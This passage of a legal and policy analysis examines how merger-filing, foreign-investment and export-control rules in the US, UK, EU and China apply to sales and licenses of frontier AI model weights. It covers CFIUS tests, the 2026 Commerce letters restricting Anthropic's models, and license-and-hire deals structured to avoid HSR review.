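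A published list would remove much of the uncertainty. New York's new office has to publish the names of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, according to Morrison Foerster. That list depends on developers filing, and it would not include an investment firm that had bought a model without training one. For transfers, a list of models would be better than a list of developers. An official could automatically add any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and add smaller ones based on test results, and the duty to notify would pass to whoever held the weights next. The list would need an exception for models whose weights are already public, since otherwise every download would be a notifiable transfer. It would also miss models that a developer had kept secret, so developers would have to report each new model to the office when they finished training it.

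With a list in place, the main remaining drawback is that it requires filings nobody needs to read closely, such as those for moving weights between two data centers run by the same provider under the same security rules. These transfers could use a short form that names the model, the recipient, the powers the recipient gains and where the weights will be stored. The waiting period could be a few days unless the reviewer asked for a full filing. Wollmann recommends a similar simplified notice for small mergers.

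Even a full form need not be a heavy burden, because the market is so small. The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), published by an industry group that opposed the longer HSR form, cites the FTC's estimate that the older form takes 37 hours on average and the longer form 105. A hundred filings on the older form would take about 3,700 hours, or roughly two people working full time for a year. HSR fees could deter a struggling developer more than the paperwork. They start at $35,000 and reach $2.46 million for the largest deals, so a rule with no minimum deal price should probably waive fees for short forms and bankruptcy sales.

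## Transfers to foreign buyers

Foreign investment laws, unlike thresholds based on price, turnover or training compute, depend on who the buyer is. Several of them already require some purchases of AI developers to wait for review. In the United States, whether a foreign buyer has to file often depends on export-control law, which restricts sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put two frontier models under export control, then lifted the controls 18 days later. A filing duty that depends on export status can therefore change within weeks.

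### When a foreign buyer must file with CFIUS

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business, but filing is mandatory only for some deals involving a "TID" (technology, infrastructure and data) U.S. business. FindLaw's *TID U.S. business* defines this as a company that makes or develops critical technologies, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or collects sensitive personal data about US citizens. The data category generally requires data on at least a million people, according to Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels* (2024). The developer of a popular chatbot may well qualify because it collects users' questions about their health and finances.

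Whether a technology is critical depends on other laws. The definition in eCFR's *Critical technologies* has six parts, most of which cover things like weapons, nuclear equipment and dangerous toxins. Two parts matter for AI models. One covers items on the Commerce Control List, the main list of civilian products with military uses, that Commerce controls under international agreements or for certain other reasons, such as regional stability. The other covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A model that export law does not control in one of these ways is not a critical technology, even if it is very capable and dangerous.

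Two kinds of deal require a filing. In the first, a foreign government holds at least 49% of the buyer's votes, and the buyer acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID business. The business can belong to any of the three categories, so a state-owned fund buying a quarter of a chatbot company might have to file because of the company's user data alone.

The second test depends on export licenses. Under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the parties must file if the business would need a US license to export its critical technology to the buyer or to anyone who holds at least 25% of the buyer's votes. This includes a buyer from a country that needs no license if a shareholder that large is from a country that does. The test replaced a list of industries in 2020, according to Kelley Drye's *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology Filings*.

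The parties must ignore most exceptions that would let the business export without a license. A few still count, including one for encryption products. Without the encryption exception, foreign investors would have to file for many ordinary software companies.

The buyer does not need to gain control for the license test to apply. As FindLaw's *Covered investment* sets out, a stake of any size is enough if it comes with one of these rights:

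- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a board seat, the right to nominate a director, or the right to observe board meetings;
- a say, beyond voting shares, in how the business uses, develops, acquires or releases critical technologies.

An investor with a 4% stake and only the right to observe board meetings meets this test. If weights counted as a critical technology, an investor with no board role but a contractual say in when the developer released a model would also meet it. CFIUS rules suit frontier developers in this respect, because a small investor can have a lot of influence over what happens to the weights.

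Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from parts of these rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. An exempt investor doesn't have to file under the license test even if it buys the whole company, although CFIUS can still review a purchase that gives the investor control.

CFIUS doesn't limit its attention to controlled technologies. Cooley's *CFIUS Non-Notified Transaction Enforcement* (2025) describes CFIUS inquiries into unfiled deals involving the law firm's clients. Of the businesses in those inquiries, 58% had no critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, though the share may differ among other firms' clients. If officials often worry about businesses outside these TID categories, a filing duty based on the categories will miss some of the deals officials most want to see.

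### When equity passes before rights do

The parties must file at least 30 days before the "completion date." Young companies often need an investor's money sooner than that, so lawyers used to split the investment into two stages. The investor paid and received shares with no special rights, then got its board seat after CFIUS approved the deal.

In May 2023 the Treasury Department published guidance that makes it much harder to delay filing by taking equity before control. The completion date is the day on which the investor first receives any equity, even if its rights come later. In Treasury's example, one company acquires 25% of another on 1 July but puts off taking control until CFIUS has finished its review. The completion date is still 1 July, so the parties must file by 1 June.

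Covington (2023), a law firm, objected that this contradicted Treasury's 2020 explanation of the rules. Lawyers had read that explanation to mean that the date was the first transfer of shares or rights that would by itself be subject to CFIUS review. Covington's example is a foreign investor that buys a passive 4.9% of a company and will get another 4.9% and a board seat if the company meets its performance targets. If the company misses them, the investor never gains a right that would have required a filing, yet under the guidance the parties apparently had to file before the first payment.

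For frontier models, the guidance delays the purchase of passive shares, which is the less dangerous part of the deal because those shares give the investor no power over the weights. The definition in eCFR's *Completion date* is based on ownership interests and changes in an investor's rights, and does not include delivery of the weights. If a foreign company licensed a copy of the weights in May and bought shares with a board seat in July, the completion date would probably be in July. A rule for model transfers should use the day the recipient first gets access to readable weights.

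### The letters to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary program for checking advanced models, in which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer. Soon afterward Anthropic, which had given the government a preview, released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Within days there were reports that users could get around those safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks.

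On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually without publishing them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter went much further, requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

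Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that US officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models. Lutnick's letter to the company threatened civil and criminal penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, HSF Kramer writes. It could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

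Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported that a second letter, on 26 June, let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, including major companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. He did not mention Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the license requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

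A third letter ended the license requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access to Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July.

The second letter resembles a review of recipients. Officials approved a list of named institutions within two weeks. But those institutions got hosted access, which Anthropic could end at any time, so officials did not have to judge whether each one could keep a copy of the weights safe.

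### Legal objections and the Legion lawsuit

Much of the criticism concerned whether using a model over the internet is an export, since users never receive the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce doesn't have that power now.

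Commerce could answer that access gives away part of the technology, because customers can distill a model by collecting its outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing and draws an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving a program's human-readable source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export, but giving them the object code does not, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

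One of the letter's two legal grounds was a regulation on military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals, including those from close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

The other ground was section 1758, which allows Commerce to set interim controls by informing a company that it needs a license (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*). It covers only technology that several departments have identified together, in a process that includes a public comment period. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed this process and whether other models, including ones with public weights, had the same abilities (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department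 on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about ordinary is-informed letters, but his argument is weak for a letter that relied on section 1758, under which the interagency process comes first.

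No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. Commerce could send a similar letter again, and the recipient would have no ruling to rely on.

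Sending a copy of the weights to a buyer abroad is an export in the ordinary sense, so the objections about remote access would not apply. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving a foreign national access to the weights is probably an export too. If Commerce learned in time that a developer was about to sell its weights to a company serving Chinese military intelligence, it would have a strong case for stopping the sale with a letter. But nothing in export law requires a developer to report a sale that needs no license.

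### Whether the letter triggered CFIUS filings

For 18 days the letter may also have changed which investors in Anthropic had to file with CFIUS. The definition of critical technologies includes whatever Commerce controls under Section 1758, so on a literal reading Mythos 5 and Fable 5 became critical technologies on 12 June. The regulation on military-intelligence users would not have had this effect by itself, because it restricts where an item may go without adding the item to the Commerce Control List.

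The rest of the filing test would then have been met. A Commerce license counts as the necessary export authorization, according to FindLaw's *U.S. regulatory authorization*, and the letter required one for every foreign person. Any non-exempt foreign investor buying a small stake with the right to observe Anthropic's board would have had to file and wait. But if Commerce had to identify the technology through the joint process first, the control was invalid and created no filing duty. An investor could not have known which reading a court would accept, so a cautious one would have filed.

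The signing date adds to the difficulty. Whether something counts as a critical technology depends on its status at the earliest of several events, which eCFR's *Applicability rule* lists. For a negotiated deal, this is normally the signing of a binding agreement. Suppose the letter was a valid control under section 1758, and three foreign investors each agree to buy 3% of Anthropic with the right to observe its board.

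The investor that signed on 11 June doesn't have to file, even if it receives its shares a week later, while the controls are in force. The investor that signed on 1 July doesn't have to file either. The investor that signed on 20 June, with closing set for 20 August, has invested in a company with a critical technology. Its filing is due by 21 July, three weeks after the license requirement ended. The rules fix the date for deciding what is critical but set no explicit date for deciding whether an export license "would be required," so this investor could argue that it no longer has to file.

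The three investors would get the same rights in the same company, and the weights would not have changed between the first signing and the last. Investors who expected a control could hurry to sign before it began, and those subject to one could wait to sign until it ended. An is-informed letter can also stay secret. Anthropic announced its letter, but an investor in another developer might depend on that company to disclose any letter it received.

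CFIUS could still have reviewed all three deals on its own initiative. Only the duty to file and wait would have applied at some times and not others. But a protection against bad buyers should not depend on whether the developer is in a dispute about its chatbot's safeguards at the time. A published list of models would avoid this problem too, if changes to it applied only to agreements signed after a stated date.

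### How export law classifies model weights

The Biden administration gave model weights their own entry on the Commerce Control List in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

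The difference could matter a good deal to a foreign buyer. Regional stability was one of the reasons for control under the entry, and items listed for that reason count as critical technologies. If the entry is still legally in force, a foreign investor in a developer of such a model may have to file with CFIUS even though Commerce would not punish an export of the weights. If it is gone, unpublished weights most likely fall under EAR99, the category for items that are subject to export law but not specifically listed. A company can send EAR99 items to most countries without a license, though not to embargoed countries or to certain military users. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download are generally outside the export rules.

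An American developer can probably sell a copy of its weights to a company in most of the world without seeking approval. CFIUS is unlikely to have jurisdiction, because a buyer that licenses a file normally acquires no interest in an American business. CFIUS would cover a foreign purchase of all the shares in test transaction (a), but probably not a foreign license in (c), even if 60 of the developer's staff joined the licensee.

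### British, European and Chinese rules

In Britain, whether a buyer must file depends on the size of the stake and the company's field of work, not on export status. A buyer must get approval before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company in the mandatory AI category, and again before going above 50% or reaching 75%. The original 2021 definition of this category covered companies developing AI for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. A frontier developer whose models find software vulnerabilities would very likely qualify.

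The UK test is easier to apply than the American one, but it misses small investors with strong rights. A 20% shareholder with a board seat and full technical access doesn't have to file, although the minister can still call in the deal. Voiding a purchase is also less useful for weights than for shares. The buyer can no longer validly vote the shares, but any copy of the weights its engineers have already made still works.

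In the EU, member states decide whether to block foreign investments. The 2019 screening regulation lets them consider the effect on AI but doesn't require any of them to have a screening law. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement that requires every member state to screen foreign investments in certain sensitive fields, including AI. It also covers EU-based buyers controlled by foreign owners. Member states have 18 months to prepare after the new regulation enters into force, so the requirement cannot apply before the middle of 2027.

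China's 2021 measures on security review of foreign investment apply to defense and other "important sectors." These include information technology, internet services and other key technologies, which in practice now cover AI, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). A foreign investor must report a deal before gaining actual control of a business in these sectors. The government can call in unreported deals for review, and it can impose conditions on deals or prohibit them.

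The Chinese authorities read these powers broadly. Their one-sentence order on Manus gave no reasons and referred to the purchase of a "project" rather than a company. Manus's move to Singapore did not protect it. O'Melveny notes that China's technology export rules could not have undone the change of ownership. American law is divided in the same way. CFIUS can undo the purchase of a company but usually has no authority over a license, while export controls can restrict the license but don't change who owns the company.

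| Regime | AI deals that must wait | Copy of the weights sold without a business | Domestic buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS (US) | Control or certain minority rights, if the developer has a critical technology that needs an export license; large stakes for government-owned buyers | Usually outside; export law may require a license | Not covered |
| National Security and Investment Act (UK) | More than 25% of a company in the AI category | No filing, but the minister can call the deal in | Covered |
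| Revised EU screening regulation | Foreign investments in AI, under each member state's law | Usually outside | Not covered unless foreign owners control the buyer |
| Security review measures (China) | Foreign investor gaining actual control in an important sector | Technology export rules may apply | Not covered |

### Domestic buyers

Because only the British system covers domestic buyers, an American company can buy an American frontier model without any security review.

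There is a reasonable case for keeping review limited to foreign buyers. The main security fear is that a hostile government will get the weights, and a foreign buyer may have to obey that government's orders. A domestic buyer answers to domestic courts, and the authorities can search its offices and prosecute its managers. Export controls would deal with resale abroad without requiring government approval for ordinary domestic deals. Limiting review to foreign buyers also leaves fewer opportunities for the kind of political bargaining that accompanied the sale of Paramount.

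Fear of foreign governments is also a reason to review domestic buyers. A foreign intelligence service that cannot buy a model can try to steal it, and theft will be easier if the new American owner has dismissed the security team. Prosecuting the thief or fining the owner would not recover the files.

Resale is a larger gap than it first appears, because weights can lawfully go abroad in two steps without a review at either one. Suppose an American investment firm buys the weights in (b). The firm has no foreign owners, so CFIUS does not review the purchase. A month later, the firm sells a copy to a company in a country that needs no license for EAR99 items. This buyer is foreign, but it probably has not bought a business, so CFIUS would have no transaction to review. Commerce requires no license unless it has sent the firm a letter.

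Foreign money can also reach a developer through an American fund. The CFIUS rules exempt a fund from the mandatory filing if an American manager runs it and its foreign investors have no control and no access to technical information. A foreign investor who does get such access must file separately. The exemption is sensible for passive investment, but CFIUS depends on the fund and its investors to describe their arrangements honestly, and they may not disclose informal access.

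A permanent export control on unpublished frontier weights would close the resale route for sellers who obey the law. It would also make many foreign investors in frontier developers file with CFIUS, because the weights would probably become a critical technology. It would not address the risk from a careless buyer that keeps the weights in the United States, and the buyer's nationality is the wrong test for that risk.

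A foreign buyer raises questions about government influence that intelligence agencies need time to answer. Treating all domestic buyers the same way would be excessive. They could use the short form, with a longer review only for those whose security looked poor. If the duty to notify passed to the buyer along with the weights, the investment firm in the resale example would have to report the sale of the copy before sending it abroad, even though its customer was buying a file and not a company.

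## Deals structured to avoid a filing

The foreign customer in the resale example avoids CFIUS review because it buys a file instead of a company. Other buyers may deliberately choose a form of deal that no filing rule covers. Under the HSR Act, the most useful form for a buyer of model weights is a nonexclusive license, which lets the buyer use a technology while the owner keeps using it.

### The nonexclusive-license rule

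The HSR Act covers purchases of assets but does not define the term. Over several decades, the FTC's Premerger Notification Office has supplied much of the definition in informal answers to lawyers' questions. The office treats an exclusive license as an asset, but not a nonexclusive one. Its treatment of nonexclusive licenses and the exception for hiring together keep test transaction (c) outside the Act.

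A license counts as exclusive only if it shuts out everyone else, including the owner. In 2000 a lawyer asked FTC staff about a company that held the license to a state university's technology. The university had kept the right to use the technology itself but had generally not done so. The staff replied that the license was nonexclusive and "not an asset" because the university had kept that right, even if it never used it or intended to. In 2005 another lawyer described an agreement that barred the owner from licensing anyone else but allowed it to make the products itself, which it had no plans to do. FTC staff considered this license nonexclusive as well.

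A developer could therefore license its weights to a single buyer, promise never to license them to anyone else, and keep only the right to run the model in its own laboratory. Under the 2005 answer, neither company would have to file.

But a narrow right can count as an asset if it is exclusive. In 2009 the FTC office agreed with a lawyer's summary of its position, which said that exclusivity in one territory or for one use may be enough. An exclusive right to use a model for reading X-rays could therefore require a filing, even though an unrestricted copy of the same model's weights would not, as long as the developer kept a copy for its own use.

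Competition law has good reason to treat exclusive and nonexclusive licenses differently. An exclusive license can take a technology away from everyone else, whereas a nonexclusive one usually leaves the owner in business and may add a competitor. But a nonexclusive license to model weights creates a security problem because it adds another holder.

### License-and-hire deals

Large technology companies have combined the exceptions for licenses and for hiring in a series of deals with AI startups. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* describes the usual pattern. The buyer pays for a nonexclusive license, and the startup often uses the money to pay its investors. The founders and main engineers resign and join the buyer, which may also pay the startup not to sue over losing them. The startup remains a separate company but operates on a much smaller scale.

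Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 is the closest of these to test transaction (c), the license with a full copy, because Inflection had trained its own large language models. According to American Action Forum, Microsoft paid $620 million to license the models and $30 million for a promise not to sue. Inflection's founders and 70 of its employees moved to Microsoft. The companies apparently made no HSR filing.

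European authorities examined the deal as a whole. In September 2024 the CMA found that the team, its know-how and the license together amounted to a business, so it could review the deal as a merger. It then cleared the deal because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. In November 2024 Germany's competition authority also concluded that the deal was a merger in substance, but it could not review it because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany. The European Commission took a similar view, but the member states that had asked it to act withdrew their requests after the Illumina ruling.

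The British and German authorities reached these conclusions under ordinary merger law, but only six and eight months after the staff had moved. Microsoft already had its license by then, so the findings would have come too late to keep the models from a dangerous buyer.

Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company, in August 2024. It reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a nonexclusive license to the company's language models and hired both founders and about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees. News outlets reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether the companies had structured the deal to avoid review. The department has not announced a result.

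Meta instead bought shares, agreeing in June 2025 to pay about $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his colleagues. Like stake (d), the purchase needed no HSR filing, but Scale did not develop frontier models and had no frontier model weights to transfer. American authorities have not challenged the deal.

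In December 2025, Nvidia made a $20 billion deal with Groq, whose chips specialize in running AI models after training. According to HSF Kramer, Groq's founder and chief executive, its president and its core engineering team took jobs at Nvidia. Groq still runs a cloud service and may license its designs to others. The Justice Department opened an inquiry shortly after the deal was announced and has since sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). No authority has announced a finding. Investigators could seek fines, but Stanciuc considers an order to undo the deal unlikely.

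Nvidia used the structure again despite the inquiry. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it agreed to pay $6 billion to license the model-building software of Poolside, a developer of AI models for programming, and to hire 109 of its staff. According to a letter about the deal, it was not an acquisition. PCWPlus' *6 milliárd dollárral építene amerikai riválist a DeepSeeknek az Nvidia*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that Nvidia would invest another $1 billion in Poolside at a pre-investment valuation of $12 billion, for a stake of about 7.7%. If the shares carry votes, that purchase may have needed an HSR filing, although an exemption covers purely passive stakes of up to 10%. The $6 billion license would not count toward the filing requirement because it is nonexclusive.

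Poolside used its own software to develop its models. That software, together with the people who know how to operate it, may be worth more to a rival than any finished model. But a review law that covered only model weights would not apply to a license for the software.

### Rule 801.90 and its cases

HSR Rule 801.90 applies to any transaction or device that the parties use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to file. The agencies must disregard the device and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

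The first cases concerned secret purchases of shares in the 1980s. An investor building a stake in a listed company had to file once the holding passed $15 million and tell the company at the same time, which would drive up the price or prompt a takeover defense. Some investors avoided this by having an investment bank buy the extra shares. Under a put-call arrangement, the bank could later require the investor to buy the shares (the put), and the investor could require the bank to sell them (the call). The government argued that the bank was the investor's agent, so the investor already held the shares. Three investors settled in 1988, including Donald Trump, who agreed to pay $750,000.

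Beazer, a British construction company, used a partnership for the same purpose. In 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares in the American company Koppers, just under the filing threshold. It then formed a partnership with two financial institutions, in which no partner had half. Because nobody controlled the partnership and it had no balance sheet, the partnership fell below the HSR Act's size test and bought more Koppers shares without filing. Beazer later bought out the institutions on terms agreed in advance. In 1992 Beazer paid $760,000 to settle the case.

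Canon and Toshiba structured their deal to save time, not to keep it secret. Toshiba, in financial trouble, agreed in March 2016 to sell its medical equipment subsidiary to Canon and wanted to book the money before its financial year ended that month. A normal filing would have taken too long. Instead, Canon paid $6.1 billion for a single nonvoting share and options on the ordinary voting shares, while a company created for the deal took the existing voting shares for a nominal payment. Canon filed afterward and exercised its options in December. The agencies argued that Canon had really owned the business since March, because the company holding the voting shares had almost nothing to gain or lose from it. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each.

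The FTC thought it saw the same pattern in November 2025, when the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk tried to buy Metsera, a developer of weight-loss drugs. Novo would have paid $6 billion in cash for convertible stock, and Metsera's shareholders would have received the money before any HSR filing. The FTC wrote to both companies' lawyers that "Firms cannot evade HSR review by disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps." Pfizer, which already had clearance for its own offer, bought Metsera instead. The FTC could object in time because the bidding was public, but it might never learn of a private license to model weights.

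After the Canon settlement, FTC staff explained that they treat a structure as an avoidance device if the benefit that led the parties to choose it comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. This applies even if the parties had a legitimate reason for wanting the benefit. Toshiba had a legitimate need for quick money, but it got the money quickly only because the filing was delayed. A structure chosen to save tax is acceptable, even if it also removes the need to file. In 2020 the staff restated the test as whether the parties would have chosen the same structure if they had not had to file and wait.

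Every enforcement case that HSF Kramer describes ended in a settlement, so none required a court to decide how far the rule extends.

CFIUS has its own avoidance rule, 31 CFR 800.213(d), which allows it to review any transaction or arrangement whose structure is "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" the foreign investment law. The rule would apply, for example, if a foreign company secretly gave an American the money to buy a developer on its behalf.

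The CFIUS rule may go further than Rule 801.90. When the FTC disregards a device under the HSR rules, it must still find a purchase of shares or assets. The CFIUS rule is worded so that an evasive structure can itself make an arrangement reviewable. Suppose a foreign company plans to buy a frontier developer, expects CFIUS to object, and instead licenses a copy of the weights and hires 60 engineers. CFIUS would have a good argument for reviewing the license. Its argument would be much weaker if the company had wanted only the weights from the start, because the company would not have changed its plans to escape review.

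### Whether license-and-hire deals break the rule

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden, asked the FTC and the Justice Department in February 2026 to investigate license-and-hire deals and "block or reverse" those that work as "de facto mergers," according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*. In March, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arguing that Groq's technology would be worth less to other licensees without the engineers who had been improving it, so the license's nonexclusive terms had little practical effect.

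Officials appointed by a Republican president have expressed similar suspicions. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January that the agency was beginning to check whether such deals were "an attempt to get around" merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division told Reuters that companies' efforts to sidestep scrutiny this way were a "red flag" (Godoy, *Acquihires, often used by Big Tech, are a 'red flag'*, 2026). A senior FTC staff member argued that the deals clearly amount to buying assets (Koenig, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, 2026). A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official said they appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026).

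The critics have a strong case that these deals are meant to avoid a filing. American Action Forum, which is fairly sympathetic to the deals, lists speed as a main attraction, because employees can start within weeks instead of waiting months or years for a merger to close. To the extent that the parties save this time by skipping the waiting period, that benefit counts as avoidance under the staff's test. Ferguson has said that companies turned to these structures because the Biden administration was trying to block all deals. That may explain the Inflection and Character.AI deals, but Meta and Nvidia made theirs after Biden left office.

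Buyers can also point to benefits unrelated to filing. A company that hires a team and licenses its software does not take over the startup's debts, customers and lawsuits. The CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, argues that the structure helps keep talent. It cites a study of biotechnology in which inventors affected by a startup's acquisition were 20% more likely to leave the buyer. If Nvidia's internal documents discuss such benefits at length and hardly mention antitrust review, the government will have a hard time proving that Nvidia structured the deal to avoid a filing. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* advises companies to consider documenting why they decided not to file.

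Even if the government proves purpose, it must still apply the HSR Act to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer's lawyers base their defense largely on this step. When the agencies disregarded the avoidance devices in the earlier cases, they found an ordinary purchase of voting shares, such as Canon's purchase of the Toshiba subsidiary. Nvidia does not own Groq and has no known plan to. If a court ignored the labels in the Groq deal, it would still find a non-exclusive license and a group of employees who changed jobs. The lawyers conclude that a deal with real economic effects is lawful even if the parties structured it to avoid a filing, unless there are further signs of subterfuge.

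The lawyers quote Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1934 that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible. They note that he still ruled against the taxpayer, because her reorganization had no economic substance. The CCIA adds that labor is not an article of commerce under the antitrust laws, and that two arrangements that need no filing separately do not need one together. For the second point it cites FTC staff answers from 2008 and 2020, but those concerned two licenses and don't settle how to treat a license that comes with most of a company's engineers.

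HSF Kramer accepts that a license described as nonexclusive may be exclusive in practice, for instance if the startup dissolves after granting it. Groq's ability to compete therefore matters more than the wording of its license. Nvidia's position will look much better if Groq designs new chips or finds another licensee. Otherwise, the government could argue that Nvidia bought the whole technology and left Groq as a shell.

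Under current law, the lawyers probably have the better argument for a startup that remains a working business. But the dispute matters less for model weights than it may seem. In (c), the developer may want to keep selling its own model, and the buyer may have no interest in owning the company. In that case, both would have chosen a license even without a filing rule, so Rule 801.90 would not apply, yet the buyer would have a complete working copy of a frontier model.

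### The claim that these exits sustain startups

Defenders of license-and-hire deals argue that the deals encourage investment in startups. Investors expect to sell their stakes later, and most sell to a larger company rather than on the stock market. A license fee lets them cash out when a full purchase looks too slow or too risky. The CCIA calls the deals a "soft landing" for struggling startups, because the specialists can continue their work at the company that hires them. It warns that a filing duty would discourage early investment.

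Research cited by American Action Forum found that the agencies challenged five purchases of startups between 2011 and 2019, or 2% of all their challenges, and 14 between 2020 and 2023, or 15.2%. These figures show that the risk of a challenge rose, but they don't measure whether startups then raised less money.

FTC Commissioner Mark Meador argued at a conference in March 2026 that if founders and investors expect to sell to a dominant company, they will fund projects that suit that company, and fewer that might replace it. MLex (2026) reported his view that stock market listings and sales to smaller or adjacent companies can raise fewer concerns.

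The funding argument is much stronger against a ban than against a filing requirement. The CCIA's own submission quotes a Justice Department official as saying that the department approved 99.5% of the mergers submitted to it for HSR review in the 2025 fiscal year. If license-and-hire deals were approved at a similar rate, a filing requirement would mean some paperwork and a month's delay for most startups. The delay could still put a company out of business if it was about to run out of cash, unless the law delayed only the transfer of the weights and let the payment go through.

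The CCIA also argues that the FTC has already looked for harm and found none, but the study it cites, which examined unreported deals, left out hiring deals.

### Developments since spring 2026

On 25 March 2026 the agencies asked the public how they should change the HSR rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment* (2026) reports an increase in unreported transactions that in practice eliminate a competitor, including some that leave the startup "intact but not competitively viable." The agencies are considering new rules for license-and-hire deals and for some sales of nonexclusive licenses. They also ask whether the current rules cover these deals adequately. That question is hard to reconcile with the FTC staff member's statement a week earlier that they clearly do.

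The comment period closed on 26 May. NetChoice (2026), another technology trade group, argued that the agencies may widen the filing duty only through formal rulemaking, not through informal clarifications. According to DLA Piper (2026), the FTC aims to propose a rule by the end of the year, but it appears not to have done so by early December. A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster* predicts a final rule in early to mid-2028, by which time developers will have replaced today's frontier models several times.

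Goodwin found no American enforcement action against a license-and-hire deal by mid-2026, so the Justice Department's inquiry into Groq may produce the first. In Europe, Nvidia is contesting the Commission's review of its purchase of the software company Run:ai. The deal fell below the usual thresholds, but Italy used its call-in power and then referred it to the Commission. According to Goodwin, the EU court held a hearing in March and should rule before the end of 2026. If Nvidia loses, member states with call-in powers will be able to refer small AI deals to the Commission despite the Illumina ruling.

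Goodwin also notes that Colorado and Washington now require merger filings. These laws do not cover deals structured to avoid a federal filing, because they apply only to companies already filing under the HSR Act.

### Counting a copy of the weights as an asset

The FTC has redefined assets for a single industry before. Drug companies often license a patent exclusively but keep the right to manufacture, and the FTC's usual approach treated such licenses as nonexclusive. The FTC (2012) proposed replacing that approach for drug patents with a test of whether the buyer gets "all commercially significant rights." Under the 2013 final rule, a license can require a filing even if the owner keeps limited manufacturing rights or helps develop and market the drug, according to JD Supra's *FTC expands reporting requirements*.

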